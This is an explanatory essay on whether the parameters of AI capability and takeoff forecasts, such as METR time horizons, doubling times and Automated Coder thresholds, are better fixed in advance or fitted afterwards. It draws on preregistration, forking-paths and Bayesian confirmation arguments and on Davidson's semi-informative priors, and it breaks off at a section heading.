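# Choosing the parameters of AI capability and takeoff forecasts before or after the trend is visible

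## The parameters of an AI forecast and when they are chosen

Forecasters usually predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve after that, by building a small mathematical model and running it forward. They first have to choose the model's parameters, such as a starting level, a growth rate, and the threshold that counts as reaching the ability in question. A forecaster can pre-specify a parameter, which means fixing it before seeing the data that will be used to test the forecast, or choose it post hoc, after looking at the data or at what the model predicts. The question is which a forecaster should do, and whether the answer is the same for every parameter.

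Three organisations supply much of the material for this debate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) times human experts on software tasks and tests AI systems on the same tasks. Epoch AI tracks the computing power, data and benchmark results behind AI progress. The AI Futures Project builds forecasting models and writes scenarios. Its best-known scenario, AI 2027, was published in April 2025 and describes AI going from automating coding to far exceeding humans in about a year.

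The choice of parameters can move a forecast by more than two decades. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, noted that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, for which hardly any data exist, can shift the predicted date of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and humans reviewed, warns that decision-makers already rely on forecasting methods that are still immature.

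### Time horizon and doubling time

Most of the forecasts at issue start from METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each AI the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

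p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the AI's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero. So the AI has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and in the 2025 data it is four to six times shorter than h.

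A two-hour horizon is easy to misread. The two hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. The horizon also does not cover every job that takes a person two hours, because the tasks tested are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in that time.

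Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon's doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and measuring the slope of a fitted straight line. The doubling time was about seven months over 2019–2025, and shorter in the recent data.

### The simplest model

Suppose that the horizon goes on doubling at a constant pace. Then its value after t months (t now stands for calendar time) is

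H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the horizon today and T is the doubling time. To get a date out of this, the forecaster names the horizon that some milestone requires, H*, and asks when H(t) reaches it. Dividing by H0 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

t = T × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and T is the time each one takes. With H0 = 5 hours, H* = 160 hours (roughly a working month) and T = 4 months, the horizon must grow by a factor of 32. That is five doublings, so the milestone arrives in 20 months.

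In early 2026, a METR forecaster looked back, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on their own predictions from a month before. When they made those predictions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held METR's time-horizon record at about five hours. At the old pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the record would reach somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster's predictions for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

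The formula also shows how much an error in each parameter moves the arrival date. H0 and H* are inside the logarithm, so getting either wrong by a factor of two moves the arrival by one doubling time, which is four months in the example. T multiplies the whole logarithm, so if the doubling time is really seven months, the 20 months become 35, and the gap is larger for more distant thresholds. Errors inside the logarithm can still be big enough to matter. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of about 11. That is three and a half doublings, which moves the arrival date by 14 months at T = 4.

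### Automated Coder, effective compute and takeoff

The milestone most often used to define H* is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies that an Automated Coder, placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its computing power, would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI.

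That model starts with the calculation above, which extends METR's trend to a guess at the horizon the milestone needs. It then adjusts the trend for three factors. Spending on chips and staff may grow more slowly than it has recently, which would bend the trend down. AI already speeds up AI research to some extent, which would bend it up. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, would also bend it up.

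A model whose only input is the date cannot represent any of this, so the larger models replace time with effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a company quadruples its training compute and adopts methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. If the horizon depends on effective compute, a slowdown in chip supply delays the milestone without changing the relation between the horizon and effective compute.

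The rate at which software efficiency improves is another uncertain input. The same Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged in August 2026 that "the same result" means equal capability, so somebody has to choose a measure of capability before effective compute can be calculated.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans. A forecaster can be right about when it starts but badly wrong about how long it lasts. Its speed depends on other parameters, such as how quickly AIs get better at choosing which experiments to run, and the METR trend is of little help in estimating those.

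### Where each number comes from

In the one-line model, METR measures H0, a regression gives T, and the forecaster chooses H* by judgment. Each of these descriptions is roughly right but incomplete.

The measured value of H0 already depends on choices. Had METR used the arithmetic mean of the human times, average task lengths would have been about 25% longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's data with an alternative statistical model and got horizons that differ from METR's mainly between 2 and 30 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its task suite gives unreliable values above 16 hours, so H0 is much less certain than the word "measured" suggests when a forecast starts from the newest systems. T comes from the slope of a regression, but someone has decided which AIs to include and that the line should be straight.

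H* is a different kind of number because no dataset contains it. For their own extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work (167 hours) for two reasons. An AI that outperforms experts given a month could write large applications or found start-ups, and a month is about how long new employees take to settle in and start doing useful work. Both reasons are sensible, but they would support two weeks or three months nearly as well.

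For the Automated Coder the range is far wider. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, asked in December 2025 whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Those two values are more than ten doublings apart, or about 41 months at T = 4. His own median was three years until April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That revision changes the simple formula's result by about six months.

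One response is to extrapolate a quantity with a clearer threshold. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The old formula then gives 5 × log2(19/1), or about 21 months. The project considers this threshold much less uncertain than the one for time horizons, which seems right. But the starting value, H0, has become harder to estimate, so much of the judgement has moved there from the threshold, H*. Kokotajlo arrived at 2 by weighing a METR study that found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, and probably understated it, against an Anthropic staff survey averaging 4, along with other estimates.

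Bigger models have more parameters that are set by judgment. The AI Futures Project said that only some of the parameter values in its December 2025 model are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kwa built a much smaller alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and he described the assumptions behind his parameters as "basically educated guesses".

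### Three things that "post-hoc" can mean

Critics and defenders of post-hoc choices often talk past each other, because the word covers three acts that deserve quite different degrees of suspicion.

One way to choose a parameter is to **estimate it from past data**. A forecaster who runs a regression on METR's results to estimate T chooses T after seeing those results but before seeing the data that will be used to test the forecast. This is legitimate, though the estimate can be poor if there is little data or the future differs from the past.

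Forecasters may also **choose the model's form after seeing the data**. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves on AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, and kept the exponential because it fitted much better. It didn't use a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have produced very different ceilings. This is ordinary good practice, but when a curve is chosen for how well it fits the data, its good fit is weaker evidence for it than if it had been chosen beforehand.

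Choosing which data to use is part of choosing a forecast's parameters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research feeding back on itself, takes its growth rate from METR's faster trend since 2023. The stated reason is that this period better captures the years in which people have applied frontier AI to research. The argument is respectable and openly made, and the author had seen both the faster and the slower figure when making it.

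A forecaster can also **change an input after seeing the output**. Someone who runs the worked example and gets 20 months might feel sure that the answer ought to be nearer 32. Raising H* from 160 hours to 1,280 gives 32 months, and nobody can prove 1,280 wrong. But the new number comes from the forecaster's feeling, even though it looks like the result of a calculation.

Documented cases are milder than this. The AI Futures Project said in its August 2026 update that its authors had tried not to look at results while setting parameters, but that Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that AI 2027's timelines and takeoff forecasts came fairly late in the project, when moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped space out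 the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and the story's dates largely stayed the same.

A surprising output may still expose a bug or a missing factor. A forecaster who distrusts the result can leave the inputs alone and publish it alongside their own estimate. Lifland did this in December 2025. His parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he reported his own view as mid-2032, mainly because of unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages.

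Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a forecaster changed a parameter in response to evidence or to get a preferred date. Kokotajlo says he made the cut from three years to one in response to a new AI system, but a forecaster who wanted an earlier date could make the same change and give the same reason. Only a record of what the forecaster knew, and when, would show which had happened.

### Fixing a rule instead of a number

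A forecaster can pre-specify a parameter by committing to a rule for calculating it instead of a fixed value. For example, the rule could set T to the slope through every record-setting model of the past three years, recomputed each January. T then changes with the evidence, but the forecaster can no longer pick whichever slope looks best when making the forecast.

A looser version is Kokotajlo's December 2025 list of the evidence he would watch for and how he would probably respond. If AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, that would count towards shorter timelines; if it doubled or grew less, that would count towards longer ones. The list gives the direction of these updates but not their size, and it doesn't cover a tripling. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessment. They say planners should revisit the assumptions behind longer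 timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. These triggers specify when to reconsider a forecast but not what the new estimate should be.

A full rule would specify the data, the calculation, the date on which to run it, and what to do if the data runs out. A forecaster who had tied H0 to METR's latest horizon in 2025 would have reached the 16-hour limit by the following May. Without a fallback, they would have had to choose a replacement after the trend was visible.

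## The case for fixing parameters in advance and the case for fitting them afterwards

Philosophers of science have long debated the timing of such choices in terms of prediction and accommodation. In the older usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes, a theory predicts a result that nobody had verified when the theory was built, and accommodates one that somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

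Suppose that in 2024 one forecaster fixed a doubling time of five months, and the next two years of data agreed with it. In 2026, a second forecaster fitted a line to the same data and also got five months. Both models now give the same forecast for 2027, but a predictivist trusts the first model more. An opponent asks how the date when someone chose a number could affect whether it is right.

### How later choices can flatter a model

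Much of the modern case for choosing in advance comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, ran an experiment that seemed to show that a song can make people younger. Twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece, and then gave their birth dates. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually accept anything below 0.05.)

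Every number in that account is true, but the psychologists had also played a third song to some students, asked ten other questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

To see how much such freedom matters, they simulated experiments on pure noise, with 15,000 samples for each scenario. A researcher who follows one fixed plan gets a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% with a choice between two outcome measures, 7.7% with the option to add participants after a disappointing result, 11.7% with the option to adjust for gender, and 12.6% with a choice of which of three experimental conditions to report. With all four freedoms, it was 60.7%. An AI forecaster has similar freedoms, such as choosing which benchmark to use, which AI models to leave out and where to start the series.

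Suppose a forecaster tries 20 useless versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of matching last year's data by luck. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 miss is 0.95^20, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one matches. Versions that share data usually aren't independent, which lowers the chance of a lucky match. The 9.5% in the simulation came from three overlapping tests, and three independent ones would have given 14.3%.

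Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a forecaster who ran only one version may still have this problem. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the analyst's choices. If the analyst chose φ after looking at y, the test is really T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have led to a different φ. Each of those other tests had its own chance of a false positive, even though nobody ran them. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore says that a valid p-value requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have done on other data.

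Gelman and Loken's best example is a pair of papers published in the same psychology journal in the same year, both about how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all the other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. Both reported statistically significant results, and each choice would have seemed natural to someone with that dataset. Similarly, a forecaster may fit a single line to METR's results since 2023 and never try another. If slower growth in the recent results would have led them to fit the whole series instead, the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

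How much weaker depends on what the forecaster is claiming. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large and measurements precise. No reasonable choice of dates or exclusions would make METR's time horizons look flat, so forking paths don't cast doubt on the growth itself, only on finer claims, such as whether the doubling time is four months or seven, or whether the curve bends upwards, one of the points disputed in the AI 2027 model.

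### Preregistration

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means committing to the steps of an analysis before knowing the results, normally by posting the plan to an independent registry. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Preregistration Revolution* that good intentions are not enough because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Researchers can sincerely but wrongly remember having expected what they found, so it helps to have a dated plan that does not depend on their memory.

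They acknowledge that there is not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes results more reproducible. When a rule required a group of clinical trials to register their main outcomes, the rate of positive results dropped sharply, but that is a correlation.

A plan doesn't have to fix every number. Nosek and colleagues recommend decision trees, which specify what the researcher will do for each way the data might turn out. This is the same idea as fixing a rule for calculating T instead of fixing T. A decision tree can be biased, for example if it has the researcher try one exclusion rule after another until the result is significant. Registration doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people see it.

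A plan can also change after the study begins. In one of their examples, a researcher finds that some infants fall asleep during her experiment, which her plan didn't foresee. She can change the plan and report the change, so readers know what she altered and why. They wouldn't know this if she had never written a plan.

Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that registering a prediction makes a theory falsifiable, while registering an analysis plan controls the rate of false positives. If a forecaster registers only "Automated Coder by 2029", events can prove the date wrong, but the forecaster may have tried 20 models to get it. Registering the method for computing the date deals with that problem.

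Preregistration also fails if people hear only about the successes. Nosek and colleagues imagine a laboratory that registers every experiment and gets a positive result once in 20 tries. Even if every experiment is impeccable, the one success is probably luck. The same can happen across a whole field. If 20 forecasters each register a useless model that has a 5% chance of looking right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will look prescient, and everybody will read that forecaster's next forecast.

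### What a successful prediction is evidence of

Forking paths concern the choice between analyses, but even within a single analysis a model can overfit, matching the noise in past data so closely that its predictions of new data get worse. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, put this problem at the centre of the debate. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

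Suppose an AI horizon really doubles twice a year. Over the first three years, the true number of doublings since the start is 0, 2, 4 and 6, but measurement error changes these to 0, 2.3, 3.8 and 6.2. A cubic curve has four free coefficients, so it can pass through all four points exactly. It then predicts 11.2 doublings for year four, when the true value is 8, which overstates the horizon about ninefold. A least-squares straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 8.1 doublings.

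Somebody who judged by fit alone would have chosen the cubic, and the result for year four shows that this would have been a mistake. This is why Hitchcock and Sober treat a successful prediction as evidence that the modeller balanced simplicity against fit instead of overfitting.

A successful prediction is indirect evidence about how the modeller worked, and sometimes a reader can check the work directly. A straight line through many points visibly has little room to overfit, so a successful prediction adds little reassurance about overfitting. When a model has dozens of adjustable inputs, a reader can't easily tell by inspection whether the builder has overfitted, so a record of correct predictions is worth much more. The argument is therefore a good reason to fix the parameters of complicated models in advance, but a weak one for simple models.

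### The Bayesian reply

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a model M after seeing data D:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

P(M) is the prior, the model's probability before taking the data into account. P(D | M) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. The formula has no term for when a forecaster chose the parameters, so if the two forecasters with the five-month doubling time use the same model and the same prior, the data support both equally, regardless of which of them wrote the number down first.

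Climate modelling provides a practical test of this reply. Climate models contain parameters that observations don't determine directly, such as the strength of aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. Scientists calibrate these parameters by adjusting them until the model reproduces past observations. Many hold that they must then confirm the model with separate data, because using the same data for both would be double-counting. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reply that on a Bayesian approach this double-counting is "entirely proper".

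A toy case in Werndl's *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation* shows why. It starts from two base models, y = mt and y = nt², where m and n are free parameters. Suppose each parameter is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and a measurement is exactly right 80% of the time, one too high 10% of the time and one too low 10% of the time. The observations are y = 2 at time 1 and y = 4 at time 2.

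The linear model gives these data a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with m = 2 and zero with m = 1 or m = 3, for an average of 0.213. The quadratic model with n = 1 predicts 1 and 4, which gives the data a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its other values give zero, so its average is 0.027. The data therefore favour the linear model by 8 to 1. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the linear one is now 89% likely. The same two observations also show that m must be 2 if the linear model is right, so they have both calibrated and confirmed the model without being counted twice.

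The averaging also penalises flexibility. If the linear model had allowed 30 equally likely values of m, its average would have been 0.64/30, or 0.021, and the quadratic model would have come out slightly ahead. But this protection works only if the forecaster sets the range of values honestly. A forecaster who sees the data and then claims that m = 2 was always the only plausible value raises the linear model's average to 0.64 and its advantage from 8:1 to 24:1. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues rejected Bayesian statistics as a cure for flexible analysis because the prior gives researchers one more thing to choose.

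Even a correctly calculated 89% only compares two models. If the true model is a third one that nobody wrote down, both may forecast badly. Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims about climate models may often be unwarranted, but they think it is a mistake to blame double-counting. AI forecasts have the same weakness, because an exponential can fit METR's data better than a straight line and still not hold until 2030.

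Bayesian statistics is also only one of several approaches. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) examines a classical hypothesis test from climate science that also used one dataset for calibration and confirmation. Cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, supports part of the case for separate data. A forecaster can use all the data for both calibration and confirmation when judging which of two models the evidence favours, but has good reason to hold some back when estimating how large the errors will be on new data. AI forecasters usually need to estimate those errors, though their published model comparisons tend to show only which model the evidence favours.

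### Glymour's problem of old evidence

The Bayesian reply has difficulty with data the forecaster already knows. If the forecaster is certain of the data, then P(D) = 1. The likelihood P(D | M) must also be 1, because conditioning on a model can't lower a probability of 1. Bayes' theorem then reduces to P(M | D) = P(M), so the data can't support any model.

This is the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and which is among the objections to Bayesianism in *Why I am not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1996). The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known for half a century that the orbit shifts by slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the difference, and it seems absurd to say that this did not support the theory.

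Almost nobody accepts the face-value reading of Glymour's result, in which only new evidence can ever count and predictivism is completely right. The philosopher Colin Howson maintains that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution, and Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. In the usual repair, as Demski describes it in *Problem of Old Evidence*, Bayesians pretend that every hypothesis was there from the start. They ask how probable the theory was before anyone had the data, then update that probability on the data.

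The repair works well enough as logic, but it creates a practical problem for forecasters because it requires a prior that nobody ever held. Suppose a forecaster first thinks of an upward-bending curve after seeing METR's latest results, and the data favour it over the old curve by 8 to 1. The new curve is now 30% likely if they judge that they would have given it a 5% chance beforehand, and 67% likely if they judge that they would have given it 20%. Hindsight bias pushes them towards the higher prior, and they have no earlier estimate to check it against.

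The Bayesian argument shows that old data can support a new model, but not that a forecaster can reliably measure that support after the fact. A forecaster who wrote down a probability for the upward-bending curve before the results came out doesn't have to imagine what it would have been.

### When the trend changes

A more practical argument for fitting parameters afterwards is that the world may change. A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, so that the old parameter values no longer describe it. Suppose a forecaster fixes the doubling time, T, at seven months and the true figure then falls to four. After 28 months the horizon has doubled seven times instead of the four forecast, so the forecast is too low by a factor of eight, and the error grows each month that the forecaster keeps the promise not to change T. The METR forecaster who underestimated progress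 in early 2026 had made a mistake of this kind.

By the same arithmetic, if the seven-month pace had continued, a forecaster who switched to four months after a few high readings would have been too high by a factor of eight. Such readings are easy to get because the measurements are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covered three and a half doublings. The argument from structural breaks therefore shows only that refitting is safer when breaks are common and measurements are good. Here, the decision to refit depends on the most recent measurements, which are the least certain.

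A pre-specified rule helps only partly. If the rule uses the past three years and the break came one year ago, the window contains two years of seven-month doublings and one year of four-month doublings, for an average doubling time of about 5.6 months. The forecast moves in the right direction but too slowly. A shorter window would catch up sooner but follow more noise. The forecaster could add a test for breaks to the rule, as in Nosek and colleagues' decision trees, but would have to choose its sensitivity. Any choice risks reacting too slowly or following noise, but the forecaster can at least make it before knowing which error would suit them.

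### When the date of a choice matters to a reader

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different readers in mind. The Bayesian formula applies to someone who knows the data, the model and every alternative, but most readers of a forecast know only what the forecaster decided to publish.

Suppose a forecaster reports that a model matched last year's data, which a sound model had an 80% chance of doing and a useless one a 5% chance. If the forecaster registered a single version in advance, a sound model is 16 times as likely as a useless one to produce this report, so a reader who started out undecided should be 94% confident that the model is sound. If the forecaster could instead try 20 versions and publish any that matched, useless versions would produce such a report 64% of the time. Even if sound versions always produced one, the ratio would be only 1.6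 to 1, so the same reader should be at most 61% confident.

Both calculations are Bayesian, and the model and the data may be exactly the same in both. They differ in how the report reached the reader. This also explains why it seems so bad to pass off an accommodation as a prediction, since the lie makes the reader take a 1.6 for a 16. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, discusses a scientist who does this and cites the view that such a lie is like fabricating results.

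If the forecaster publishes all 20 versions, with the prior weight of each and how well it fitted, it no longer matters when the parameters were chosen. Readers can see the 19 failures and do the calculation themselves, with other weights if they prefer. *False-Positive Psychology* recommends something close to this. It asks researchers to set a rule in advance for when they will stop collecting data, but otherwise relies mainly on disclosure, with researchers listing every variable, reporting every condition, and showing the results with and without each adjustment. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* goes further and argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference.

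That seems right statistically, but full disclosure is hard. A forecaster can list the versions they ran but not the ones they would have run on different data, which are the ones that worry Gelman and Loken. A reader also can't confirm that the list is complete. Preregistration is an easy way to prove that there was only one version, or at least that the forecaster chose it without knowing how well it would do.

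For a parameter that comes from judgement, such as the horizon an Automated Coder needs, there may be no list, and outsiders can then check almost nothing except when the parameter was chosen.

### Few data points, fast change and forecasters with views

Several features of AI forecasting strengthen both sides of this argument. One is that there is very little data. METR's trend line has only one point for each AI model. A flexible curve can fit almost any pattern in so few points, which is a reason to choose its form in advance. But a value fixed early rests on even fewer points and is more likely to be wrong.

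Forecasters also have too little data for some of the better compromises. Nosek and colleagues suggest that researchers explore half of a dataset and keep the other half sealed for testing, but half of METR's points would be too few to estimate a doubling time with any precision. Gelman and Loken reach a similar conclusion about wars and financial crises, where researchers can't simply collect more cases, and advise analysing every relevant comparison instead of one. For a forecaster, this would mean publishing the result under every reasonable start date and curve.

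Fast change makes parameters fixed in advance outdated within months, but it also means that someone who pre-specifies a doubling time for the coming year will learn within months whether it was accurate, faster than in most fields where people preregister studies. This test is less demanding than it looks, though. Nosek and colleagues warn that when next year's values depend closely on this year's, a researcher who has seen this year's values is only partly blind to next year's. The next AI model's horizon is likely to be somewhat above the last one's, so a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting that.

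Finally, everyone who forecasts AI has already seen some of the data. Gelman and Loken, who mostly work with public data on elections and the economy, consider preregistration "close to meaningless" for data they already know well. The same goes for a plan written today to analyse METR's published results. But a forecaster can still make a real commitment about results for AI models that nobody has trained yet.

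A parameter fixed in advance will still reflect what the forecaster already believes. Someone who has argued in public that AI will soon automate research can register a short doubling time as easily as they could fit one later. Registration then preserves the bias, although it does prevent the forecaster from quietly adjusting the number when the results disappoint. Some of what looks like bias may also be knowledge, because people who work with these systems every day notice things that no benchmark has measured yet. A rule they fixed a year ago doesn't let them use what they have noticed since.

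## Setting priors and anchors before looking at the trend

Some parameters have to come from outside the trend, including the forecaster's prior and the anchor, a reference quantity for how much capability or compute a milestone requires. Two reports on AGI (artificial general intelligence) from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, choose these parameters in different ways. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took a prior from the history of other technologies. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors started from the computation done by brains and by evolution. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

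### Counting years of failure

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has learned only the yearly research inputs and that nobody has built AGI. They have never heard of GPT-3 or seen a benchmark, so their beliefs are a prior with respect to that evidence.

The simplest way to turn years of failure into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 is 20%.

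The rule gives implausibly high probabilities before any failures have been observed. Applied at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, with one-year trials, it gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

Davidson keeps the structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The **first-trial probability** is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The **number of virtual successes** sets how quickly failures lower that chance, as if the forecaster had already seen a few imaginary trials. The **regime start** is the date from which failures count. The **trial definition** is what counts as one trial, which could be a year or a certain amount of growth in research or compute.

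If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). If the chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without AGI, 0.1 virtual successes would lower it to 1/600, which Davidson thought an overreaction to 50 fairly unsurprising failures. Using 10 would lower it only to 1/105, which he thought too small a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and a value of 1 gives 1/150.

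With one virtual success the whole forecast fits on a line. Let b = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1. The chance of failing the next trial is (b+n)/(b+n+1), the chance of then failing the one after is (b+n+1)/(b+n+2), and so on. When m of these are multiplied together, almost everything cancels:

P(no AGI in the next m years after n failures) = (b+n)/(b+n+m)

For a forecast covering 2020–2036, m is 16, and counting failures from 1956 gives n = 64. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299, so the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379 and the chance of AGI is 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI is 1 − 163/179, or 8.9%. If only failures since 2012 count, perhaps because earlier researchers lacked the necessary computers, n drops to 8 and the chance with 1/100 rises to 1 − 107/123, or 13%.

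Even with no failures, a prior of 1/100 gives only a 14% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/300 gives 5%. The long record of failure therefore matters less than people tend to assume. Someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries, because 64 years of failure can't justify a number that low.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability largely determines the forecast. To choose it, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

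He found that the most informative reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he adjusted for the missing failures. This class gave him a lower bound of 1/3000, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare, which suggested a ceiling of 1/130. He got another ceiling, 1/100, by considering how many transformative technologies the same method would predict if applied to every field trying to build one. Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but resolving them is the least like building AGI.

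Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction. In the formula, a change of that size can lower the 2036 estimate to 1.6% or raise it to 8.9%.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research. People can argue about that 50% chance without believing in trials. This helps answer a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of the report, who objected that no clear-cut "first trial" exists and that giving it a probability makes no sense. The objection is right if taken literally.

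The assumption of a constant chance each year is harder to defend, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested it with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the same chance of success in the first century. His estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These increases are modest but depend on not knowing how many achievements remain.

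### From 4% to 8%

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 8%, about double what the formula gives for 1/300, because he also ran the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. He calibrated it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same 4% as before. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, which means more trials each year and raises the estimate to 8%. In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This version gives 15%, partly because compute was growing even faster and partly because he put half the weight on a late regime start.

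Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then updated these weights on the failure to develop AGI so far. Less aggressive inputs give 1%, and more aggressive inputs give 18%. In Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the central distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

The rule for updating the weights is fixed in advance, and it can have surprising results. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible and the rest to the formula with a 1956 start. A first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%. Without the weight on impossibility, the figures would have been 8.9% and 18%. A forecaster who expected AGI to come quickly has more reason to treat its absence as evidence that it is impossible.

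The compute version also needed a forecast of spending, and actual spending has already passed one of the inputs. Davidson's conservative case had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, which recalculates one of his later models, cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

### When the answer helps to choose the inputs

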